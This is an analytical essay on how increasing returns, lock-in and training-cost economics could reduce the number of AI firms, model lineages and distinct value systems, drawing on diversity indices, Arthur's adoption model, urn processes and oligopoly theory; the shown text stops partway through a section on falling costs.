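# Increasing returns and winner-take-all competition as threats to the diversity of AI lineages

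## Firms, lineages and value systems

A market has increasing returns when being ahead or larger makes it cheaper or easier to get further ahead. If the effect is strong enough, competition can end with one supplier or a handful, an outcome economists call winner-take-all. Advanced AI models have some features that favor this outcome. They cost a great deal to train and little to copy, their users produce data that can improve them, and they already help with research on their successors.

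Concentration in the AI industry raises concerns about values as well as the usual ones about prices and quality. Some people want the future to contain several independently built families of AI models with different values, and an industry that shrank to one or two families might not provide that. How much would be lost depends on whether the number of firms, model families or distinct sets of values falls, since any one of these can fall while the other two stay the same.

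### How models are made, and how they descend from one another

A general-purpose AI model goes through two main phases of training. In pre-training, developers train it on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a *base model*, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers have the model imitate good example answers, then reward it for outputs they want and penalise it for outputs they don't. Most of a model's manner, its more specialised skills and its stated values come from this phase. One developer can do the pre-training and another the post-training.

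The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has documented the whole process for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the larger version spent about 47 days in base training and about 9 in post-training, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The team made three variants from its base models: Think, which reasons at length before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, a research version made by applying reward-based training directly to the base model.

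Those three variants belong to one *lineage*, a set of models linked by descent. One model can descend from another in three ways. The most direct is to copy the weights, the numerical parameters that training sets, and continue from there, as the Olmo team did with its own base models. An outside firm can do the same with any open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The second is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a different model, the "teacher", by training on its outputs. The third is continuity within one developer, where a new model starts from fresh weights but inherits its predecessor's data and methods. Descent can show up in behaviour. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of language models from how they function, without release dates, and largely recovered the real order of succession, including the step from Meta's Llama 2 to Llama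 3.

A model can inherit from others by more than one route. Meta made its small Llama 3.2 models by cutting parameters out of Llama 3.1 and then distilling, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts. Olmo 3's ancestry is more complicated. Its developer trained the base model itself, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the smaller Think model's post-training to some 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version continued from an early stage of Think and added material from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so it has at least five outside ancestors. Counting lineages therefore requires deciding how much borrowed training makes two models related, and no threshold is obviously right.

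A *value system*, unlike a firm or a lineage, is the stable pattern of priorities a model shows when considerations conflict. You can't identify it from a list of stated values, because nearly every developer's list would include honesty and kindness. Models differ in which of these they put first when the two conflict, as when a user asks for a frank opinion of a manuscript he is plainly proud of.

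Shared descent is a fairly weak reason to expect similar values, and unrelated models can also resemble each other. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* gives an example, though it concerns how small models internally represent true statements, not their values. The researchers had predicted that an internal arrangement common to many models came from shared lineage. The prediction failed when two models trained from scratch with no teacher ranked fifth and seventh of fourteen, above both distilled Llama models.

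### Why some people want several lineages

The case for several lineages is that they hedge against uncertainty about which values are right. If AI systems come to do much of the world's work and make many of its decisions, and all of them share one set of values, a mistake in that set could become permanent, with nothing outside it to expose the error. Forethought, a research organisation, makes a related argument about humans in *The value of moral diversity*: each additional person in power is another chance that somebody holds the correct values, and powerful people who disagree with one another may reflect better than a single ruler surrounded by flatterers. But each additional person also raises the chance that someone in power is willing to destroy a great deal. On assumptions it admits are shaky, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million. That estimate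 assumes the powerholders differ as much as two humans picked at random, so it can't be applied to AI lineages.

### Counting firms and counting lineages

Downloads of open-weight models show how much a count by firm can differ from a count by lineage. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the publisher with the largest share of downloads was lmstudio-community, at 16.4 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But lmstudio-community specialises in repackaging other developers' models so that they run more efficiently. For some analyses, the paper therefore credits downloads to whoever made the base model. This comes close to counting lineages, though counting by publisher is also legitimate.

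Economists summarize market shares in a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's share. With shares written as fractions, the index ranges from near 0 for many tiny firms to 1 for a monopoly. (Antitrust agencies write shares as percentages, so their scale runs to 10,000.) If every user has one supplier, the index is the probability that two users picked at random have the same one.

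The raw index is awkward to reason with. If a market of 100 equal firms shrinks to 10 equal firms, the probability that two random users have different suppliers falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, even though nine-tenths of the firms have gone. Ecologists had the same problem when counting species, and Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), argued for converting such indices into *effective numbers*. For the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the effective number is the number of equal-sized competitors that would give the same concentration. It equals 1 divided by the index, so in the example it falls from 100 to 10.

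Suppose four AI firms, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. Their squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to an index of 0.30, so the effective number of firms is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. Because the shares are unequal, the market is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms.

Suppose next that B and D stop training their own base models and build on A's. They keep their customers, brands and prices, so the firm index is still 0.30. Counted by lineage, though, A's family now has 80 percent of the market and C's has 20 percent. The squared shares are 0.64 and 0.04, so the lineage index is 0.68 and the effective number of lineages has dropped to about 1.5.

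If A had bought B and D outright, the firm index would have risen to 0.68, or 6,800 on the scale the US agencies use. The agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the Trump administration has kept them, as the law firm Covington noted in *Considering judicial treatment of the 2023 merger guidelines* (2025). A switch to a shared base model has the same effect on the lineage count as a merger, but it doesn't change the firm index, which merger review relies on.

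### Counting value systems

Both calculations treat the things they count as completely different from one another. For lineages C and A that may be far from true. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, worked out how to drop the assumption. They were writing for ecologists, whose usual indices rated six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. In its simplest version their measure is

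D = 1 / Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

where the sum runs over every pair i and j, including each item paired with itself. The terms are:

- pᵢ is the share of lineage i, here 0.8 for A's and 0.2 for C's.
- Zᵢⱼ is the similarity of lineages i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Any lineage has similarity 1 with itself.
- The sum is the similarity one should expect between two randomly chosen bits of AI use, and D, its reciprocal, is an effective number.

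If B and D did not change A's values, and the values of the two lineages are 0.9 similar, we can calculate how *ordinary* each lineage is, meaning its average similarity to all the systems in use, weighted by market share. This is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 for A's lineage and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 for C's. The average of these two figures, again weighted by market share, is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.968. Its reciprocal is about 1.03, so the four firms and two lineages amount to barely more than one value system.

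The other two counts are special cases of the same formula. It gives the firm count, 3.3, when the similarity between different firms is set to 0. It gives the lineage count, 1.5, when the similarity is set to 1 for firms that share a lineage and 0 for the rest. The second result follows from Leinster and Cobbold's proof that merging two identical species into one leaves the diversity unchanged.

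Their full formula also has a setting, q, for how much weight to give small players. At q = 0 a rare species matters nearly as much as a common one. At q = 2 the formula is the one above, and as q grows without limit only the most dominant type matters. Ecological rankings can flip with this choice, so it is worth checking on the example:

| | q = 0 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
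| Lineages | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Value systems (similarity 0.9) | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

The setting changes the number of firms considerably but barely changes the number of value systems. The bottom row depends almost entirely on similarity. If every pair of lineages has the same similarity z, the sum in the formula equals z + (1 − z) × H, where H is the lineages' Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so D can never exceed 1/z, however many lineages there are. At a similarity of 0.9 the limit is 1.11, so D would be only slightly higher for a thousand equal lineages than for the two in the example. At 0.5 the limit is 2.

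The number of value systems need not fall with the number of lineages. B and D could post-train A's model towards priorities quite unlike A's, which would leave more value systems than lineages. An experiment by Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, had a somewhat similar structure. They started from identical copies of one small language model, trained each copy on a different slice of text, and then retrained the group on its own pooled output for ten rounds. Averaged over those rounds, groups of four predicted real text better than a single model or a group of sixteen. Their effective number (the q = 1 version, with similarity ignored) counts the group of four as four distinct models, although all four belong to one lineage by descent.

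### What the 0.9 would have to measure

The example assumed a similarity of 0.9. A later section gives measured figures for real models, but it is easy to mistake a measure of something else for a measure of how similar two models' values are.

In *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), Leinster suggests a simple way to measure the similarity of two species, as the fraction of listed traits that both have or both lack. For AI models, the traits could be dilemmas. A researcher could give two models 100 dilemmas, each with two defensible options, and reword each one several times to check that the choice is stable. If the models choose the same option in 90 of them, their similarity is 0.9.

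The result then depends on which dilemmas are on the list. Leinster and Cobbold give the example of malaria parasites, where two strains can look nearly identical across the whole genome but differ clearly in the region that determines how the immune system recognises them. Two AI assistants could likewise respond the same way to thousands of everyday requests but differently in the rare cases where, say, obedience conflicts with preventing harm. If the purpose of several lineages is to guard against one mistaken value system, the dilemmas tested should be those rare cases.

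Easy dilemmas also inflate the figure. If two models choose independently and each picks the popular option 95 percent of the time, they will agree in 90.5 percent of cases (0.95² + 0.05²). Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a similar effect using right and wrong answers instead of values. They examined 72 language models' answers to 14,042 exam questions, on which earlier methods had found striking excess agreement. Once they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

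A lack of excess agreement doesn't necessarily mean that models are independent. When Jo and colleagues looked at OpenAI's models alone, they could not distinguish the excess agreement from noise, although those models probably share much of their design and training. Without other developers' models for comparison, the method treated the agreement as an effect of the questions. The excess reappeared when they added other developers' models. Any similarity score therefore depends on the questions, the models compared and an assumption about how much agreement to expect anyway.

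The formula also leaves out the source of the agreement, which matters. If two lineages reach the same priorities separately, their agreement is at least some evidence for those priorities, but it is hardly any if both learned them from the same teacher.

Economic pressure can reduce the number of firms, lineages or value systems. A merger removes a firm but may leave both firms' models in use. A company that replaces its own base model with a rival's removes a lineage but not a firm. Developers competing for the same customers could make their models' values more alike without eliminating any firm or lineage. Assessing a force that pushes AI towards a single winner therefore requires asking which of these numbers it reduces, and by how much.

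## How a small lead can become permanent

A lead becomes permanent when it changes the choices of the people who come later. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) uses a simple model to show how this can happen. Most of the model had already appeared in his working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Arthur was thinking of contests such as the one between steam, electric and petrol cars in the 1890s, but the model fits anything that improves as more people adopt it.

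### Two technologies and two types of adopter

In Arthur's model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. People adopt one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of them, the R-types, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, the S-types, for B. Both types also gain from earlier adoption, because experience with a technology leads to better versions of it. The payoffs are:

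| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already adopted each technology, r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds, and the a and b terms are what each type would get from a technology with no adopters.

Suppose R-types prefer A by 2 units, S-types prefer B by 2 units, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. An R-type will choose A until B is 2/0.1 = 20 adopters ahead, which is enough to offset the 2 units. An S-type will likewise choose B until A is 20 ahead. While neither has that lead, A's lead goes up or down by one with each adopter, as if decided by a coin toss, because the two types arrive in random order. Once A is 20 ahead, S-types choose it too (assuming that someone who is indifferent follows the crowd), so its lead can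 only grow. This is *lock-in*, a state in which one option keeps winning because it is ahead, even if another would serve better.

Lock-in takes 400 adopters on average, because the expected square of the lead in a fair random walk equals the number of steps taken, and this walk stops when the square reaches 20², or 400. Half of all races end within about 300 adopters, while one in ten lasts beyond 800. In a race that ends after exactly 400, the winner has 210 adopters and the loser 190. The winner's lead is now permanent, but an observer could not tell that from its 52.5 percent market share.

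The worse technology can win. If the S-types prefer B by only 1 unit, A needs a lead of 10 to win them over, while B still needs a lead of 20 to win over the R-types. The R-types' preference is stronger, so people as a group would be better off if everyone used A, but B still wins one race in three.

Early accidents decide the result only under increasing returns. If earlier adopters made no difference to the payoffs, the same people would each pick their favourite and the accidents would average out. The lead would drift at random and grow much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adopters a typical lead would be about 100, which is a split of 50.5 to 49.5. If each earlier adopter instead *subtracted* 0.1 from a technology's payoff, as when hydroelectric power uses up the good dam sites, a technology that got more than 20 ahead would lose even its natural supporters until the other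 caught up. The shares would then be even closer to equal.

Arthur also considered how a government could keep two options alive by subsidising the one that has fallen behind. Suppose A is 100 ahead in the example. An S-type now gets 8 units more from A than from B, so a subsidy to B below 8 changes nothing. A subsidy above 12 makes both types choose B, which then starts to drive out A. A subsidy of 10 makes the two types choose differently again, but only until A's lead grows or shrinks by 20, when the market locks in again. Anyone hoping to preserve several AI lineages by supporting the weaker ones would have to keep adjusting the support.

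### When increasing returns stop short of monopoly

In Arthur's main model there is always a single winner in the end. A more flexible family of models treats options as bins and adopters as balls. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a wide class of these, which mathematicians call Pólya urns. In the version that Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, analysed, the chance that the next adopter picks option i is

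xᵢᵖ / Σ xⱼᵖ

where xᵢ is the number who have already picked option i, the sum runs over all the options, and the power p sets the strength of the feedback. Two equally good options, one with 60 percent of the market, show what the power does:

| Power p | Chance that the next adopter picks the leader | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Equal shares |
| 1 | 60% | Stable shares, set by chance |
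| 2 | 69% | One winner |

Suppose the chance that a new adopter picks an option is proportional to its number of users raised to some power. At a power of 0.5, the leader attracts a smaller share of new adopters than it has of existing ones, so its share falls. At a power of 2, it attracts a larger share, so its share rises. At a power of exactly 1, it attracts new adopters in proportion to its current share, so the shares set by early chance tend to persist. In that case, if two options start with one adopter each, every final split is equally likely. A popular option attracts more users at all three powers, but it takes the whole market only when the power exceeds 1.

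A device from *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) makes it easiest to see why a power of 1 is the dividing line. Each option has its own clock, and its average wait for the next adopter is 1/kᵖ when it already has k. Running the clocks side by side reproduces the urn exactly. At a power of 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. An option can therefore gain unlimited adopters in a finite time, and the first to do so leaves its rival permanently stuck at the number it had reached. At a power of 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so neither option can gain unlimited adopters in a finite time.

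Strong feedback can settle a race almost immediately. If two options start with one adopter each and the power is 2, there is a 54 percent chance that one of them gets every later adopter. A lead is also hard to reverse in a large market. Oliveira (2018) proved in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that at any power above 1, an option with more than half of the adopters at a late stage will very probably keep its lead.

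But how long a monopoly takes to form depends heavily on the power. In a market large enough for chance to average out, a leader with a 60 percent share reaches 90 percent after the market has grown about elevenfold if the power is 2, but only after it has grown by a factor of tens of millions if the power is 1.1. In the mathematics, both powers eventually produce one winner, but no actual market would grow by tens of millions of times before something else changed.

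So far the options have been equally good. Gottfried and Grosskinsky also work out what happens when they aren't, by multiplying each option's term in the formula by a fixed attractiveness. Suppose one of two options is 10 percent more attractive:

- At a power of 0.5 it ends up with about 55 percent of the market, and at 0.9 with about 72 percent.
- At a power of 1 its share approaches 100 percent. The other option goes on gaining adopters without limit, but they become a vanishing fraction of the total.
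- At a power of 2 it can lose. In a large market it wins if it starts with more than about 47.6 percent of the adopters and loses if it starts with less.

Moderate feedback therefore magnifies a real difference in quality, but strong feedback can override it. At a power of 1, a lineage whose share shrinks toward zero still exists, and its developer may even be growing, but it adds almost nothing to the effective number of lineages.

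### Superstars and copied workers

A competitor with a small advantage can also take a whole market without any feedback from past users. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the American economist Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to one excellent one. Second, technology lets a singer make a recording for a million buyers with the same effort as for a hundred. If most listeners prefer the slightly better singer and can all buy her recording, she gets most of the sales.

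In *Stardom and Talent* (2005), Moshe Adler writes that economists have never agreed on how talent and success are related. He thinks stars can emerge even among equally talented artists, because people enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the work with others who know it. An artist's popularity therefore attracts more fans, as in Arthur's model.

Most work has never fitted Rosen's account, because a worker can't record a day's labour and sell it a million times. The best accountant in a city can fill only one job, so other accountants fill the rest. An AI worker can be copied, so it doesn't have that limit. If two AI accountants do work worth $100 and $99 an hour, and each costs $5 an hour to run, the second must charge at least $5 to break even, which leaves a client $94 better off. The first is only about 1 percent better, but it can charge $5.90, leave the client $94.10 better off,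 and take every job. Its owner would then make only 90 cents an hour on each copy.

The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to a whole economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). His "ems" are emulations of individual people's brains that run on computers and can do the same work as the original people. He expects most ems to be copies of a thousand or fewer people, chosen because they are the most productive at the jobs that need doing. An employer could search widely for a suitable person, train one em, and then copy the trained em as often as there is work for it. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan.

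His estimate depends on employers largely agreeing about who is best. If they want different things, or if a job rewards local experience that a copy would have to acquire again, more originals would find work. Employers might also pay for variety, since copies of one person share that person's blind spots and a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, has argued that employers would favour docile ems. That would change the winners' values, however many winners there were. Two ems of the same person may also come to want different things after decades in different jobs.

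Even so, Hanson forecasts hundreds of winners, mainly because jobs differ and different people are best at them. These differences may do less to protect diversity among general-purpose AI models. If one model is slightly better than its rivals at accounting, translation and programming, copies of it could take over all three occupations.

Copying alone doesn't make any winner permanent. If a third accountant appears whose work is worth $101 an hour, it takes all the jobs from the first. A different lineage could dominate such a market every year. A lead lasts only if the leader gains something from it, such as user data, revenue or research help that makes its next model better.

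### The dispute over lock-in

Scholars disagree about how often markets really lock in to an inferior option. The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with it although August Dvorak's later layout was much better: few people learned Dvorak because few machines used it, which in turn kept the number of Dvorak machines low. He repeated a claim that a typist who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

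In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied that this literature mixes up claims of very different strength about *path dependence*, meaning that early events affect where a process ends up. The weakest claim is only that a choice lasts. Clocks still run clockwise, for example, though Arthur mentions one from 1433 in Florence cathedral whose hands ran the other way. The anticlockwise convention disappeared after about 1550, and nobody is worse off for that. A stronger claim is that people regret the choice later but couldn't have known better at the time. The strongest is that people could have known a better option was available and still failed to get it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common, but they consider the third very hard to establish and reject the usual evidence for it. Their earlier research had found serious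 problems with the QWERTY story, and they deny that VHS was notably inferior to Beta, the video format it defeated.

They also doubt the theory behind the strongest claim, because it leaves out what people do when they foresee a loss. In Arthur's model, nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. Suppose A is worth 10 units to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 9 and gains 0.3. If each adopter takes whichever is worth more at the time, everyone picks A. By the 101st adopter, A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 39 if everyone had chosen it. But an owner of B who foresaw this could make up the difference by paying the first four adopters 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 units, a total of 2.2. From the fifth on, adopters would choose B without being paid.

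The argument applies well to AI, where firms own their models, raise money on their prospects and can sell below cost for years. But it works better early than late. If B's owner waits until A has 100 adopters, the same calculation gives about 207 units. A's owner can also pay subsidies, and may be able to pay more if A is already profitable.

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), David answered that Liebowitz and Margolis had misdescribed path dependence. They had likened it to chaos theory, in which tiny differences in a system's starting point lead to very different results even though chance plays no part. David's definition instead concerns processes in which chance plays a part along the way. Such a process is path dependent if the long-run probabilities of its outcomes depend on its own history. The definition does not imply that the outcome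 is unpredictable or inefficient. In a related paper, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David states that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. He leaves the question of how much of the economy works this way to empirical research.

David's reply defends the concept successfully but does little to support the QWERTY story, because he chose not to discuss particular cases. He therefore leaves unmet his critics' demand for evidence that a better option was available. Much of this dispute doesn't matter for the diversity of AI lineages. Suppose two equally good lineages compete and one wins by luck. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard nothing has gone wrong, because users have a product as good as the one they lost, but people who wanted two lineages as a hedge against mistaken values have lost that hedge. The usual remedy, in which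 the owner of a better product profits by rescuing it, is also weaker here, because no owner collects the benefit that a spare lineage provides to everyone else.

### Strength, saturation and resets

The theory alone cannot predict how many AI lineages will survive, because the answer depends on quantities that the theory assumes, including the strength of the feedback. Gottfried and Grosskinsky admit that the feedback functions in these models are largely hypothetical and can hardly be measured in real systems. Feedback is also hard to separate from quality, since a popular product may be popular because it is good.

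Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, uses separate terms for the effects of popularity and quality. His model, which he presents as a synthesis of existing theories, concerns software markets in which AI has made products cheap to build. A product's chance of winning a newly available user is proportional to its current popularity, raised to a power, times a factor for its quality. To attract new users as fast as the leader does, a challenger with a quarter of the leader's users needs a quality factor twice the leader's if the power is 0.5, four times if it is 1, and sixteen times if it is 2. Catovic also lets existing users switch products, which makes an established lead worth less than in Arthur's model, where adopters keep their first choice for life.

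The gains from adoption may also level off, in which case, as Arthur pointed out, both technologies can survive. In the example with preferences of 2 units, suppose that each technology stops improving after its first 15 adopters. Adoption can then add at most 1.5 units, which is too little to outweigh anyone's preference, so the market never locks in. If each stops improving after 100 adopters instead, about a quarter of races lock in before the improvement ends, and in the rest the technologies share the market permanently. For AI, the question is whether the millionth user's data still improve a model noticeably, and whether that improvement is large compared with the differences that lead people to prefer one model over another.

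New generations of technology can also restart the race. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, suggest that language models progress too fast for any leader's dominance to be stable, although they also warn that the market could lock in to an inferior technology. They make both points in passing and test neither. In Arthur's model, rapid progress can prevent most lock-in if both sides start again from zero with each new generation. If a new generation arrives after every 100 adopters, only about 9 percent of generations last long enough to lock in.

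That figure applies when the previous winner starts the next generation with no advantage. If its money, data or research tools give it a head start of 10 adopters, it will win three-quarters of the races that end in lock-in.

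## The cost of training a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Training it costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so training is a *fixed cost*. Each answer the finished model gives adds a small cost, mostly for chips and electricity. A developer with many customers can spread the training cost across them, while a small rival with an equally good model must charge more or lose money.

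Economists call an industry a *natural monopoly* if one firm could supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, write the condition as C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given amount and Q₁ and Q₂ are any two amounts that add up to Q. If training a frontier model costs $25 billion a year and answering everyone's questions costs another $300 billion, one firm could do all of it for $325 billion, but four firms that each train their own model would need $400 billion. The extra $75 billion, which an economist might call waste, is what it costs to have four lineages instead of one.

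Goldstein and Salib deny that AI meets the condition. They argue that a high fixed cost is not enough, because a factory that makes ping-pong balls eventually reaches capacity, and a second firm may then be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first. This comparison doesn't fit AI models very well. A developer that runs out of capacity can buy more chips and copy the same model onto them, without training it again. Their other arguments, about how large the fixed cost is and how fast it falls, are stronger.

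### Compute, data and talent

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) makes the fullest economic case for expecting concentration. It divides a developer's costs into pre-training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of use, and the low cost of running the model. Because one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, a developer that has pre-trained a model to serve one industry has already paid most of the cost of entering the next.

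Pre-training needs computing power, data and skilled people, and Korinek and Vipra argue that a leader has an advantage in obtaining each of them:

- The computing power behind frontier models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. One company, Nvidia, sold nearly all the data-centre chips.
- Good public text is running out, which favours companies that own large private stores of it. Newcomers also find more of the web closed to them than the first developers did: 79 percent of American news sites now block OpenAI's data-collecting software.
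- Researchers prefer to work where they will have the most computing power and the best colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them.

Yet Korinek and Vipra found the market fiercely competitive in November 2024. Sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all others a year earlier. When users compared answers without a fixed standard, the top-ranked model had only a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

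Revenue was much less evenly spread than capability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39 percent of spending on generative AI and Microsoft received 30 percent. Both relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, so one lineage accounted for 69 percent of the market.

Low prices are good evidence that firms are competing, but they also suggest that the competition may not last. If prices cover only running costs, investors have to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the early days of digital platforms, when many firms lost money for years in the hope of being among the few to survive.

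### How many firms can recover the cost

Cournot competition, a standard economic model, gives a rough idea of how many developers a market can support. Suppose buyers spend a total of S a year on frontier models, whatever the price, and N identical firms each decide how much to supply (by choosing how many chips to run, for instance). The price then settles at the level where everything sells, so if the firms together supply Q units, the price p is S/Q.

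When a firm supplies one more unit, it earns p on that unit but lowers the price of everything it sells by about p/Q. It sells Q/N units, so the lower price costs it p/N. It therefore keeps expanding until p − p/N equals c, the cost of running the model for one more unit. Its margin is then p/N on each unit, or 1/N of its revenue. Each firm's revenue is S/N, so it has S/N² left after running costs.

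A firm can stay in the market only if that amount covers its fixed cost F. Setting S/N² equal to F gives the largest number of firms that can survive:

N = √(S/F)

The figures below are illustrative, in billions of dollars a year:

| Total spending S | Fixed cost F | Firms that fit | Revenue of each | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 4 | 100 | 25 |
| 400 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 100 |
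| 1,600 | 100 | 4 | 400 | 100 |
| 1,600 | 25 | 8 | 200 | 25 |

In the first row, a fifth firm would reduce each firm's revenue to $80 billion and its margin to a fifth of that, or $16 billion, which is too little to cover the $25 billion bill. Quadrupling the market only doubles the number of firms because each extra competitor takes customers and also lowers the price.

A firm that builds on another developer's base model doesn't pay F, so N is closer to a count of lineages than of firms. N also covers only commercial lineages, because a government or charity can train a model without recovering the cost from customers.

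The result changes under Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices instead of quantities and buyers see no difference between their products. Any firm could then take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others, so the price would fall to the running cost and no firm would recover F. A second developer that foresaw this would not train a model, so only one firm could recover F. Korinek and Vipra thought the market in 2024 was close to Bertrand competition.

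Differences between models soften this result. If some customers prefer one model's manner or judgment, its developer can charge a little more without losing them. Distinct values could therefore help several lineages survive, provided customers notice and care about the differences. Developers that make their models more alike to win each other's customers may make it harder for all of them to pay for the next training run.

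### When firms raise the cost themselves

The formula assumes that F, the fixed cost, depends only on the technology. The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) studied industries where firms choose much of their fixed cost themselves, by spending on advertising or research that makes buyers willing to pay more. When such a market grows, each firm has more to gain from outspending its rivals, so the fixed cost rises too and the number of firms need not rise. In the last two rows of the table, a market four times as large has room for eight firms if F stays at $25 billion, but for only four if competition drives F up to $100 billion.

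In a simple version of Sutton's model, firms choose their quality as well as their quantity, and customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar. If raising quality by 1 percent raises the fixed cost by β percent, the number of firms satisfies

(N − 1)²/N = β/2

The number of firms that can survive no longer depends on the size of the market. It is four if β is 4.5 and two if β is 1. When β is low, a firm can pull ahead cheaply, so rivals spend heavily relative to their revenue and fewer of them survive.

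AI developers choose how much to spend on a training run, and scaling research lets them predict fairly reliably how much improvement the money will buy. Goldstein and Salib stress that the improvement is small, since doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If doubling quality multiplied the fixed cost by 1,000, β would be about 10, and the market would have room for six firms. If it multiplied the cost by 10, there would be room for three.

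But quality in Sutton's model means what customers will pay for, which may have little to do with test scores. A slightly more accurate model might be worth far more to a company that wants to leave it working unsupervised for a week. Small technical improvements would then bring large commercial rewards, and β would be low even though technical progress was expensive.

### What it costs now

Cost estimates for single training runs are patchy and out of date. OpenAI has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Korinek and Vipra cite an Epoch AI estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Goldstein and Salib mention speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. By extrapolation, a successor to Gemini Ultra would have cost roughly $4 billion by 2026 if spending had continued to triple each year.

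New AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves few other places where anyone could start a frontier lineage. The largest data centre in operation in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking was Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

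According to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), five companies (Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) expected to make about $700 billion in capital investments in 2026. They are borrowing to fund these investments. The Bank of England warned in late November that AI borrowing was adding to financial risks, and Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year.

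None of these numbers equals F. The $700 billion figure is far too high because many of those chips will run models for customers, and that cost grows with use. The price of a final training run is too low because it leaves out salaries, failed experiments and earlier trial runs.

Goldstein and Salib's argument depends heavily on this choice. They reason that if $1 billion of training and about $5 billion of running costs bring in more than $10 billion of revenue, the fixed cost can't be keeping competitors out. Ramzanali gives 2025 revenues of $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic. With S at the combined $17 billion, the formula gives four firms if F is $1 billion and two if F is $4 billion. Including Google and others would raise S and allow more firms. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers are losing money, and attribute this mainly to spending on research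 and growth. But if a developer has to repeat that research every year to stay at the frontier, that research is part of the fixed cost.

### Cheaper followers

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) examined five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that fast.

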